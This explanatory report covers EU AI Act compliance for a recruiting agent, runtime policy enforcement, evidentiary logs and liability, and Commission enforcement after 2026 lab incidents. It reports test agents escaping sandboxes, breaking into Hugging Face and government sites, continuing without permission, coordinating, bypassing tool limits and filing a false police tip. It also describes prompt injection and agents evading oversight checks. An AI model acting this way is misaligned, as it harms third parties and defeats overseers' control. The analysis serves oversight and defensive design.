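If a Spanish town hall uses the recruiting agent, it must also assess the agent's effects on fundamental rights, which the private employer does not have to do. The duty starts on 2 December 2027 with the other high-risk rules, but the deadline is August 2030 for an older agent whose design has not changed. Under the amended Article 27, the AI Office must develop a questionnaire template, including an automated tool, to simplify compliance for deployers. The template was still a draft in November 2026.

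The town hall will submit the completed template with its results. Article 27, which Mishcon de Reya reproduces, lets the town hall rely on an earlier assessment of a similar case or one the provider has carried out.

The amendments also let a deployer copy or refer to relevant parts of its data protection impact assessment, which the GDPR requires for risky uses of personal data. The questions below paraphrase Article 27, and the answers are invented.

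| Question | Where the town hall might find its answer |
| --- | --- |
| How, how often and for how long will you use the agent? | Mostly new text about its recruitment process |
| Who is likely to be affected? | The data protection assessment |
| What harm could they suffer? | The data protection assessment for leaked medical details, and new text for lower scores after a career break |
| Who will oversee the agent? | New text describing the recruiters' role and authority |
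| What will you do if harm occurs? | New text on complaints and on suspending the agent |

Cross-references save work, but they could also lead the town hall to treat discrimination as a side issue in a document about data. Direct questions about discrimination in the questionnaire can reduce that risk.

*Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the AI Act* (2025), by the Spanish consumer organisation CECU, criticises the assessments for their limited scope and minimal procedural safeguards. It calls for active participation and effective transparency. The amendments leave the scope unchanged, and a template cannot widen it, but the AI Office could include a question in the template about whom the deployer consulted. Otherwise, a town hall could complete the form without speaking to any job applicants.

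## Enforcing policy while an agent runs and keeping usable evidence

A town hall can describe its safeguards accurately in an impact assessment and still run an agent that does not follow them. Several technical papers from 2026 try to address this by turning duties such as human oversight into rules that software enforces while the agent runs, and into records that an investigator can use afterwards.

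### Why an instruction is weaker than an outside check

Anything else in the model's context, including CVs from strangers, can override an instruction such as "never reject anyone without a recruiter's approval". *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* says that a prompt makes bad sequences of actions less likely but doesn't make any of them impossible.

Even a rare failure becomes likely over enough cases. If the model followed the instruction 99.5% of the time (an invented figure) and cases were independent, a vacancy with 300 rejections would have a 78% chance of at least one unapproved email.

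*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, argues that training cannot replace an outside check on an agent's actions, though better training leaves fewer bad proposals to catch. Nobody can verify that a model will obey under every hostile input, and obedience leaves no record that anyone applied a policy. Training also rewards measurable proxies for what developers want, so a model's aims may differ from what its user authorised.

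Ordinary access permissions would not prevent the leak from a medical certificate, because the recruiting agent needs permission both to open attachments and to send email. A content filter might catch a diagnosis in the email but miss a harmless-looking remark that the agent took from the certificate, such as "she may need time off in May". An agent that can write and run code could also bypass checks inside its own code.

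Nannini and colleagues argue that any European standard for the AI Act's cybersecurity article will have to address privilege limits in the architecture around the model. They infer this from what the article requires when an agent can use tools, so the conclusion does not depend on the unfinished draft of the standard.

### Rules that take earlier steps into account

*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* defines a policy as a function:

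`π(A, P, s, Σ) → [0, 1]`

- A is the agent's identity, with registered details such as its purpose and owner.
- P is the path so far: every completed step, with its input and output.
- s is the action the agent proposes next, with its input but no result yet.
- Σ (sigma) holds shared facts about all the organisation's agents, such as which of them have read confidential data.

The result is the probability that carrying out s would break the policy. Most practical policies return only 0 or 1. Ordinary access control is a special case in which the result depends only on the agent and the type of action.

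The function must be deterministic, meaning that the same inputs always give the same result. An auditor with the stored inputs can then rerun the policy and check the decision. A company can use a second language model to evaluate the first, but that model's verdict counts as another step in P, and a fixed rule determines what follows from it.

#### One rule for rejections

The paper's approval rule for high-risk agents returns 1 if the agent proposes an external action and the path P contains no human approval. Taken literally, the rule would let one approval release every later action on the same path. If the recruiting agent handled a whole vacancy in one run, a recruiter's approval of the first rejection would also release all the later ones.

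A version for the recruiting agent has to tie the approval to the applicant and the ranking:

- Return 0 if the proposed action is not a rejection email.
- Return 0 if P contains an approval by a named recruiter who is responsible for this vacancy, and the approval covers this applicant and the current version of the ranking.
- Return 1 in every other case.

For applicant 212, the rule would work like this:

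| Before the agent proposes the rejection | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Nobody has approved the ranking | 1 |
| Marta Ruiz, the recruiter, approved version 3, and the agent then rescored applicant 212 in version 4 | 1 |
| A sales manager approved version 4 | 1 |
| Marta Ruiz approved version 4, including applicant 212 | 0 |

A separate program, which the paper calls the Policy Engine, intercepts each proposed action and evaluates the rules. It then allows the action, blocks it or pauses the task. After the rescoring in the second row, a pause makes the most sense. The engine shows Ruiz the new score. If she approves, her approval becomes a step in P, and the same rule then returns 0.

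The rule can't detect whether Ruiz read the application. The employer could add a second rule that returns 1 after her twentieth approval in an hour, which allows an average of three minutes for each. If she supervises several agents, this second rule needs the count from Σ. It would stop her from confirming 300 rejections in ten minutes, but not from clicking "approve" every three minutes while she does something else.

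#### Many rules at once

When several rules apply, the engine combines their results into one score:

`v = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂)…(1 − πₙ)`

Suppose three rules return 0.2, 0.2 and 0.3. The combined score is 1 − 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 0.55. An engine with a threshold of 0.5 would pause this action even though no single rule reached it, a problem the paper acknowledges. The formula also gives the true probability of a violation only if the rules are independent, and in practice they often overlap. For example, an email containing health data could trigger both a rule on sensitive data and a rule on external messages.

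The engine should complete as much useful work as possible while keeping the expected number of violations across all the organisation's agents within a budget. If it only had to limit violations, it could block every task. A budget suits commercial risks better than legal duties, because the AI Act does not allow employers any unlawful rejections. Legal limits are better written as rules that return 1 and always trigger a pause or a block.

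The scores also need to be calibrated, so that about 70% of the actions a rule scores at 0.7 are violations. Checking this requires many past runs in which people have labelled the violations, and the paper says there isn't yet enough of this data. It therefore recommends running each new rule in a log-only mode before enforcing it.

*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* is a conceptual paper and reports no experiments. It describes an implementation from Kyvvu, a company with which two of the paper's writers are affiliated. The implementation treats scores as measures of severity rather than probabilities.

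### Whose authority the agent is using

The rejection rule works only if the engine can identify Marta Ruiz as the approver and this particular agent as the proposer. Surapani and colleagues treat this as a question of who is authorised to take a specific action, on whose behalf and for which task.

Many programs identify themselves with an API key, a password-like string that works for whoever holds it. If all the vendor's agents share one key, the applicant database can't distinguish the recruiting agent from a test copy on an engineer's laptop. A useful identity record lists the individual agent, its operator, the person who authorised it, its tools and the period of validity. Surapani and colleagues would also require fresh approval whenever someone adds a tool, because a new tool lets the agent do more even if its code hasn't changed.

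An identity doesn't establish what the agent may do for a particular person. OAuth, a widely used standard for letting one program act on a user's behalf, expresses permissions as "scopes". A scope such as "email.send" doesn't specify the task or the recipients. Surapani and colleagues propose an "authorization envelope" that lists the permitted operations, objects, recipients and period, and says how far the agent may delegate. For the check on a foreign diploma, two envelopes might look like this:

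| | From Marta Ruiz to the recruiting agent | From the recruiting agent to the diploma agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Task | Process applications for warehouse manager | Check one diploma |
| May read | Applications for this vacancy | Applicant 212's diploma |
| May write or send | Scores, and emails to these applicants | One reply to the recruiting agent |
| Valid until | 31 March | Ten minutes after the request |
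| May delegate | Diploma checks only | Nothing |

Permissions shrink at each handover, which engineers call attenuation. Some digital tokens already work this way, because a holder can add restrictions but can't remove them. If each party also signs what it passes on, an investigator can trace the diploma agent's actions back to Ruiz. The signature proves that someone used Ruiz's key, but not that she understood what the agents would do with her authority.

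Few organisations seem to have such a chain. Surapani and colleagues cite a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance and the company Strata in which only 28% of organisations could trace agents' actions to a human sponsor in all their environments. They add that the figure may not be representative, but NIST's project on agent identity has identified a similar gap.

#### Where to put the check

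Surapani and colleagues trace a hypothetical attack on a calendar assistant. A user asks for a summary of the week's meetings, and one invitation contains a line asking for the user's salary details to be emailed to an outside address. When the assistant proposes to look up the salary, a policy check blocks the lookup because the user delegated only reading the calendar and the request came from untrusted text. The check therefore does not need to recognise the invitation as an attack. It blocks the outgoing email for the same reasons, records the rule it applied and lets the user review the refusal.

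A check beside the agent's planning software can trace the request to the invitation, but the agent can bypass it by reaching the email service another way. A check at the email service covers every message, but the only information it has is a valid credential and an outside address. Surapani and colleagues therefore recommend checks at several points.

This approach protects the recruiting agent less well. A candidate might hide text in a CV that tells the agent to give it the top score, and the employer has authorised the agent to write scores. A rule against acting on untrusted text wouldn't help either, because every score depends on a CV that a stranger wrote.

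Two of the review's writers rated ten families of security mechanisms against seven requirements, and initially disagreed on nine of the 70 ratings. The review contains no test results for the enforcement systems it describes. No family rated better than "partial" on the requirement to limit what an agent may infer by combining sources that it may read separately. For example, an agent with access to both job applications and staff calendars might work out that an internal candidate is pregnant, and none of the mechanisms reliably prevents that.

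The paper also rates a commercial platform, Amazon Bedrock Agents, from its documentation. The platform did well on checking every call, but it had no way to narrow permissions when one agent calls another, and its credentials didn't identify the person behind the task.

### When an intact log can't settle the question

Janssen (2026), in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, sets out a test for whether a record can establish a legal fact. It applies to yes-or-no questions about specific events, such as whether protected data left the organisation or whether a person could have intervened. The record must contain two things:

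- **Typing:** labels that connect events to legal categories, such as "attachment 3 contains health data".
- **The relevant relation:** the link on which the answer depends, such as "this sentence came from attachment 3" or "this permission was still valid when the agent used it".

Suppose the log shows that the agent opened an attachment at 10:40 and emailed the hiring manager at 10:44. The agent had permission for both actions. An investigator might suspect that health data reached the manager but couldn't confirm it from this log.

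The table below gives two invented versions of the log entry for applicant 212's rejection.

| Field | Bare entry | Fuller entry |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time | 14 March 2028, 10:44:06 | 14 March 2028, 10:44:06 |
| Action | Send email: permitted | Send rejection to applicant 212: decision on access to employment |
| Authority | None | Marta Ruiz's delegation for this vacancy, valid until 31 March and not revoked |
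| Policy version | None | Rejection rule, version 12, result 0 |
| Data used | None | CV, job requirements (version 3) and earlier application; score 54, cut-off 60 |
| Human decision | None | Ruiz had the application open for 2 minutes 50 seconds and approved ranking version 4 at 10:41:30; the engine held the email until then |

A regulator asks whether someone with authority could have stopped this email. The regulator can't tell from the bare entry, because "permitted" might mean that a recruiter approved the rejection or only that the agent had access to the mail server. The fuller entry shows that the engine waited for Ruiz, who had authority over the vacancy and had almost three minutes to refuse.

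On Janssen's reading, the bare entry may satisfy the recording duty in Article 12 but still leave the employer unable to show that the oversight required by Article 14 was possible. Janssen calls this reading defensible but contestable, and doesn't claim that the Act requires a particular format.

Even the fuller entry can't show whether the earlier application lowered the score. Janssen also excludes fairness from the criterion, because fairness depends on a pattern across many decisions. To investigate discrimination, a regulator would need to run a statistical analysis on comparable entries for all 400 applicants.

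The criterion is close to true by definition, because Janssen defines a bare log as one without legal labels or links and then points out that nobody can use it to answer questions about labels and links. The criterion is still a useful checklist for a vendor designing a log. Whether it identifies a real problem depends on what companies' logs contain and how much experts can work out without the extra fields.

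Janssen has designed an experiment to test the second point. Three panels of practitioners in fields such as data protection and audit would judge the same cases, drawn from EU enforcement over automated decisions. The first panel would receive only an action log. The second would also receive a map of where the data came from and went, and the third would receive a record with both legal labels and links. Participants would answer "yes", "no" or "cannot determine", and Janssen would compare their answers with those of two independent coders. If the panel with only the action log did as well as the one with the full record on questions about relations, the criterion would be false or trivial. As of July 2026, Janssen had not set the panel sizes or recruited anyone, so the experiment had no results.

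### Vague rules, altered logs, privacy and cost

Some duties are hard to translate into code. To enforce "rank fairly", the vendor has to choose a substitute rule, such as pausing the agent if men's and women's pass rates differ by more than ten percentage points after 100 applications. This rule could miss discrimination against disabled applicants or pause a fair process because of a chance difference.

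An agent might also learn to get around the rules. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* says an agent with a long memory and access to its own scores could reach a forbidden result through steps that each look harmless. The paper assumes that agents don't yet do this but calls the assumption fragile, and Nannini and colleagues already treat evasion of oversight as a risk that arises from training. A simpler problem is that if the agent writes a script and runs it as one step, the engine may check only the run command and miss the 50 emails the script sends.

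Engineers can make a log tamper-evident by adding to each entry a hash, a short code calculated from the previous entry. If someone later alters an entry, it no longer matches the hash in the next one. A person who controls the whole log could recalculate every hash, so the vendor should also deposit copies of the hashes with an outside party. These measures can reveal later changes to the log, but not that a developer labelled health data as "general" from the start.

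To protect the personal data in fuller logs, *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* suggests two levels of access. Auditors could routinely see the time, the rule and the result, while only people investigating an incident could open the CV or the email.

Interruptions may be the main drawback of running the engine, because the paper recommends that agents stop working when the engine fails, wherever the law requires the engine's guarantees. The paper says the checks should add little time compared with the model's own processing, but gives no measurements.

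### What the records are worth in court

A firm's records will soon matter more in some compensation claims. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), treats software as a product. It applies to products that firms place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* gives the original wording, "after 9 December", which the EU corrected in May 2026. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*.

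Under the directive, an injured person doesn't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless, only that the product was defective and caused the damage. But only certain kinds of damage count:

- death or personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm;
- damage to property, unless the owner uses it exclusively for professional purposes;
- destruction or corruption of data that isn't used for professional purposes.

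Losing a chance at a job is not on this list. Applicant 212 could claim only if a defect in the agent had caused something like a diagnosed psychological illness, which would be hard to prove. The company whose invoice agent sent €400,000 to a stranger couldn't claim, because only natural persons have the right to claim.

The directive would help someone whose home assistant deleted 8,000 family photos when told to tidy a laptop. She first needs enough evidence to make her claim plausible, such as an old list of files and the assistant's message that it had "removed duplicates". The court can then order the developer to disclose relevant evidence it holds, as far as is necessary and proportionate. The court can also protect trade secrets and require the developer to present the evidence in an understandable form, which is difficult when the logs contain a million unlabelled entries.

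The court presumes that the assistant was defective if the developer withholds the log, or if the claimant proves an obvious malfunction in ordinary use or a breach of a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of damage. If a defect is established and the damage is typical of such a defect, the court presumes that the defect caused it. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, she need only show that a defect or a causal link is likely.

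The developer can rebut all these presumptions. A record showing that she saw a list of the 8,000 files and approved their deletion would be a strong defence.

The duty to disclose covers only evidence the defendant has, so the presumption for withholding evidence may not apply to a developer that never kept a log. But without a log, the developer has little evidence to rebut the other presumptions. Courts will also have to decide whether the AI Act's logging duty counts as a safety requirement meant to prevent a particular kind of damage.

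Firms should keep their records longer than the AI Act's six-month minimum for logs. An injured person has three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and who is liable, and the right to compensation generally lasts ten years.

The directive also limits the defence that an agent changed after the sale. A manufacturer can normally avoid liability by proving that the defect probably arose later, but not if the cause was software, an update or a missing safety update within its control. Control includes the ability to supply updates, so a vendor that still updates its agent would find it hard to blame a defect on drift. If several firms are liable, the injured person can claim from any of them, and no contract between the firms can remove that right.

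A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have done more for job applicants. The European Commission proposed it in September 2022 to cover claims based on fault. It would have let courts order firms to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume a causal link between a firm's fault and the system's output. The Commission's examples included discrimination in recruitment that involved AI. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

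Applicant 212 therefore has to rely on national liability law, equality law and data protection law. EU equality law shifts the burden of proof to the employer once an applicant establishes facts that suggest discrimination. The employer would then need something like the fuller log entry to defend itself.

### Who answers under Spanish data protection guidance

Spain's data protection authority (AEPD) published its guidance on agents on 18 February 2026, according to A&O Shearman's *AEPD publishes guidance on Agentic Artificial Intelligence from a data protection perspective* (2026). The AEPD's *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026) describes itself as introductory, and many of its measures are suggestions, but it states firmly that using an agent doesn't relieve an organisation of its duties.

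The Spanish employer therefore remains the controller, the party legally responsible for the processing. If the vendor runs the agent as a service, the vendor is a processor, which handles personal data on the employer's behalf. For other firms, the AEPD suggests considering what their role would be without an agent. A checking service hired by the employer would be a processor if a clerk sent it the foreign diploma, so it is also a processor when an agent does. A university that confirms a degree from its own records would probably be a separate controller in both cases.

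The employer can't pass its responsibility to the recruiter either. The AEPD lists shifting all responsibility to users or human supervisors as one of the threats agents bring. It recommends human approval before irreversible actions, such as sending communications, which supports holding each rejection until Ruiz confirms it.

The AEPD also suggests that effective supervision requires a person with authority to change the result, suitable training, independence from pressure, and enough information and time for each decision. That person must also exercise their judgement diligently. The fuller log entry can show that Ruiz had authority and how long she had the application open, but not that a manager told her to clear the list by noon. It therefore makes sense to add the regular audits of human supervision that the AEPD recommends.

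The AEPD wants organisations to be able to repeat a decision, which means keeping the inputs, the intermediate data and the settings that control randomness. To avoid storing the same content everywhere, it advises that a component serving several purposes, such as a language model, keep only the origin and type of each request, while each process keeps its own log. If the model's developer follows this advice, it will not have the prompts behind applicant 212's score, so the vendor has to capture them at the time and store them under the employer's retention rules.

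The logs are also a form of staff monitoring, because a year of approvals would show how fast Ruiz works and how often she disagrees with the agent. The AEPD suggests pseudonymising such records and setting expiry dates. The employer could replace Ruiz's name in the log with a code and store the key separately, so that an investigator could still identify her but a colleague browsing the log could not.

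## Agent incidents of 2026 and EU enforcement against model providers

The recruiting vendor can block unapproved rejections and keep a full log, but it doesn't control the model that chooses the agent's actions. The model's developer has separate duties under Articles 51 to 55 of the AI Act, which the Commission enforces. In the summer of 2026, agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing broke into other organisations' systems, and the Commission had to decide what those duties cover.

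### What the model's developer owes

Article 53 applies to every provider of a general-purpose model, though open-source models are exempt from some of its duties. The provider must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content. It must also give firms that build on the model enough information to understand what the model can and can't do, including how it can interact with outside software. Article 54 requires providers based outside the EU to appoint a representative in the EU.

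Article 55 adds duties for providers of models with systemic risk. They must evaluate their models, including through adversarial tests, and assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level. They must also track serious incidents, report them to the AI Office without undue delay, and protect the models and their physical infrastructure against cyberattacks.

Article 51 presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold, using criteria in Annex XIII that include the model's autonomy, the tools it can access and its number of users. A model trained with half the threshold could be designated if it worked for days without supervision and operated other software well. Under Article 52, a provider whose model meets the threshold has two weeks to notify the Commission, and may argue that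 the model exceptionally poses no systemic risk.

### What the Code of Practice adds

The Code of Practice of July 2025 turns these articles into more specific commitments. Providers can use it to demonstrate compliance. OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed it. Its safety chapter requires signatories to assess four risks in every case: loss of control over a model, offensive cyber capabilities, help with weapons of mass destruction, and harmful manipulation.

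The European Commission lists several passages of the Code that concern agents. They cover a model's autonomy and access to tools, and suggest measures for settings with many agents, such as ways to identify models and monitor incidents. Evaluators should also test a model with the tools and supporting software it would have in its expected use. A model without tools can look much safer than the same model inside an agent. But a realistic test also gives a capable model more means to cause harm, so the test environment has to be secure.

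The Code sets deadlines for the first report of a serious incident:

| Event | Latest initial report after the provider becomes aware |
| --- | --- |
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and the theft of a model | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

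The provider then sends updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The deadlines resemble those in Article 73 for high-risk systems, but the Code's category for cybersecurity breaches is broader than the Act's definition of a serious incident. That definition covers a breach only if it leads to one of the listed harms, such as serious damage to property.

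#### Who is responsible inside the company

Commitment 8 requires a signatory to allocate four responsibilities, according to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026). The posts in the right-hand column are invented.

| Responsibility | What it involves | Who might hold it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Risk oversight | Supervising how the company assesses and reduces risks | A committee of the board |
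| Risk ownership | Managing the risks and the response to incidents | The head of research |
| Risk support and monitoring | Helping the owners and tracking the risks | A chief risk officer |
| Risk assurance | Checking whether the measures are adequate | Internal auditors or outside reviewers |

The company must describe this allocation of responsibility in its safety framework, which explains how it manages systemic risk. It must also give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power. A company would not meet the commitment if it made its head of research responsible for a risk but that person can't see the monitoring data or can't stop a training run.

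### The Commission's powers and its 36 evaluators

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties in stages. It can demand documents and information under Article 91. If the answers are insufficient, or it wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so under Article 92. Article 93 lets it require a provider to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

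The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a developer with a turnover of €10 billion could owe up to €300 million. The Commission can also fine a developer for giving misleading answers or refusing access to a model, without proving that the model was unsafe.

An implementing regulation has governed the details of evaluations and proceedings since 10 August. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* page, the regulation covers subjects including the technical means of access to a model, the selection of experts, and a provider's right to see the file and respond to preliminary findings.

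If the Commission withdrew the model behind the recruiting agent, the vendor would have to replace it and repeat its tests, even though the vendor had done nothing wrong. The vendor's contract with the Spanish employer should therefore cover this.

The Commission has few people for this work. The unit that evaluates models has 36, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. Pisonero Hernández, writing for Agence Europe before the powers took effect, put the AI Office's staff at 140, of whom 40 worked on AI safety. In July the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, announced a call to expand evaluation capacity, which is meant to be ready by 2027 (*Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity*).

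### OpenAI's agents inside Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI ran several models with fewer safeguards than its public products have in order to measure how well the models could carry out cyberattacks. Agents escaped the isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for answers to the test. They also broke into parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure.

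OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to an internal research model that the company did not intend to release. Agents that OpenAI meant to keep separate had begun exchanging messages and dividing up the work. Some declined to take part, and others continued despite recognising that they probably lacked permission. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

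OpenAI kept records of the agents' messages, actions and written reasoning, which its investigators could later read. But during these evaluations, OpenAI was not running the software it uses to check models' reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. OpenAI says the monitoring system it had in August would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

An internal team had noticed warning signs in late May, when it saw an agent using the improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. The leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know how significant this was, and the evaluations resumed after repairs. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion on its own systems and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI's security alert came on 19 July, and the company connected the two events the next day. OpenAI (2026) disclosed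 its involvement on 21 July.

OpenAI accepted responsibility as a company. Its Safety and Security Committee oversaw the review, the security firm CrowdStrike helped check the findings, and the research organisations METR and Redwood Research published their own report on the models' behaviour. Of the responsibilities in Commitment 8, oversight and assurance are easy to identify from outside, but ownership is harder because OpenAI's published account does not name who decided to resume the evaluations.

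OpenAI has since begun to clarify who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. For the most severe alerts, responders should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The company now also requires monitoring of its more capable models' reasoning during training and evaluations that involve tools.

### Anthropic's test runs and the false murder tip

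According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 evaluation runs in which its model Claude could have obtained internet access. Anthropic found three in which Claude had reached the open internet from a test environment. Across these runs, Claude gained unauthorised access to three organisations.

Anthropic widened that search and found a case it had missed. SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* reports that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into a third party's system in January 2026.

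In its later assessment, Anthropic described the models' actions as misaligned but narrow in scope. Claude kept working on the exercises it had been given, did not coordinate with other agents and did not try to hide evidence. The company considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. However, in one of its own experiments, researchers edited a transcript to make it clearer that the target was real, and Claude Mythos 5 still attacked, even though it acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm.

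On 9 October Anthropic published a further set of cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude had run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, reached restricted data and avoided limits on its own web tool. Some of the websites involved belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic notified each agency, briefed the White House and described the real-world impact as minimal. It did not name the organisations, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. These are good reasons, but withholding the names makes it hard for outsiders to check the claim of minimal impact.

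On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and performing example tasks on randomly selected webpages, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). It submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website, where the tip was marked as spam. Anthropic notified the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). The police publicly called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

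In this task, the website was picked at random and the model chose the action, so no person approved either. A rule outside the model that blocked every form submission to a live site would have stopped the tip, with no need to judge whether it was true. Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that Anthropic has since gone further and cut live web access for its internal evaluations.

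#### How long detection and reporting took

| Start | End | Time between them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An OpenAI team sees warning signs, late May | OpenAI's security alert, 19 July | About 8 weeks |
| OpenAI's agents start running code on Hugging Face's servers, 11 July | OpenAI connects its models to the intrusion, 20 July | 9 days |
| An early Claude Opus 4.6 breaks into a system, January | Anthropic discloses the case, 9 September | At least 7 months |
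| Claude Haiku 4.5 sends the false tip, 18 July | Anthropic notifies the police, 7 October | 81 days |

In these delays, the companies had recorded much of what happened, but nobody had examined the right records in time or passed on what they meant. Anthropic found its cybersecurity cases by going back through stored transcripts, and it could identify the model, date and task behind the Philadelphia tip. A logging duty like the one in Article 12 would therefore have changed little. Live monitoring, and a named person with the authority to act on an alert, would probably have helped more.

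### The Commission's questions, August to December 2026

In late August the Commission used its new powers for the first time. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Commission demanded information from leading developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright, without naming the companies. On 11 September Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that providers should "get their house in order" and that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, notes that the Commission had not previously publicly mentioned a recall in connection with specific incidents.

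On 9 October the Act's scientific panel of independent experts held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents, according to the European Commission. Virkkunen told the panel that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world. The questions included whether companies run their models in environments they can't escape.

OpenAI and Anthropic had already supplied documents voluntarily. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews, reports that the AI Office judged these documents insufficient and sent both companies formal requests. A company can choose what to leave out of a voluntary answer, but it can be fined for an incorrect or misleading answer to a formal request.

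In November the Commission asked both companies for more information. According to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, it asked how many incidents had occurred, where they affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor. That difficulty could matter a great deal for OpenAI's remedy, which relies heavily on reading models' written reasoning.

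By 6 December the Commission had not opened formal proceedings against either company. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the Commission was preparing to do so, possibly in December or January. The Commission's spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies. Earlier headlines about an EU "investigation" therefore refer to a stage when the Commission was asking questions but had not formally accused anyone of an infringement.

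### Whether the Act covers a laboratory's own tests

The incidents happened during testing or internal use. According to Constantin, lawyers argued in October that the Commission has no authority over laboratory tests because the Act excludes research and testing before market entry. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before their release. On this reading, the Act regulates products, so OpenAI can't breach it with a model it never meant to sell.

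The Commission can make only limited use of the exception for tests in real-world conditions. The Act defines such tests as planned trials of an AI system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory. OpenAI did not plan for its agents to reach Hugging Face, so the intrusion does not easily fit the definition.

The case for coverage rests mainly on Article 55, which requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from a model's "development", as well as from its sale and use. The word "development" would add little if the duty began only at release. According to Stanciuc, people familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Virkkunen said in July that providers must evaluate advanced models before placing them on the EU market, which also supports the view that the duty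 starts before release.

The Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models also support this argument. They treat a model's life as beginning with its main training run, and count the provider's later work on it as part of the same model. A provider might therefore have to answer for risks it ignored while building a model it has since released. Whether it does could differ between the models involved.

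| Model | Status when the incident happened | How well the testing exclusion fits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's internal research model | Not intended for release | Well, unless it shares its main training run with a released model |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, which copied some of Hugging Face's private data | OpenAI's flagship, according to Stan | Poorly, if it was already on the EU market |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Not yet released | Fairly well, though Anthropic later released the finished model |
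| Claude Haiku 4.5, which sent the false tip | On the market since October 2025 | Poorly, but one false tip in Philadelphia is hardly a systemic risk in the EU |

The lawyers' objection is strongest for the internal research model, which did most of the damage. The Commission has a better case where a released model took part, or where it can show that a company neglected the risk assessment or security of models it sells in the EU. According to Cornelißen, the Commission has declined to specify which versions are available in the EU, so outsiders can't easily tell how much of the activity involved those versions.

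If the exclusion applies in full, a developer could use its most dangerous model internally for years without any duties under Article 55. If it doesn't, developers might avoid the demanding tests the Code requires, or become less willing to publish what goes wrong. The Commission could reduce that risk by penalising developers for weak containment and late reporting rather than for tests that reveal dangerous behaviour.

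*EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) describes the cases as the first test of this question. The Commission could answer it in a formal decision, which the companies could challenge before the EU courts.

### Calls for the EU to verify developers' claims

In November, three civil-society groups (The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain) wrote to EU leaders about enforcement, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell. According to Uuk, they want the Commission to follow up its information requests, where necessary, with every further step the Act allows, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market.

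They also point out that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and they ask the EU to build the capacity to verify those declarations, for example on computing power and evaluation results. A provider's own figure for computing power can determine whether Article 51 presumes that its model poses a systemic risk, so an error in that figure could keep the model out of the stricter category.

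Anthropic's missed case is good evidence for this request. The company had a strong reason to search its records thoroughly and published what it found, but it still overlooked a break-in. Outside reviewers can help, as METR and Redwood Research did at OpenAI, but OpenAI invited them and agreed the terms. An evaluation under Article 92 would not require the developer's invitation.

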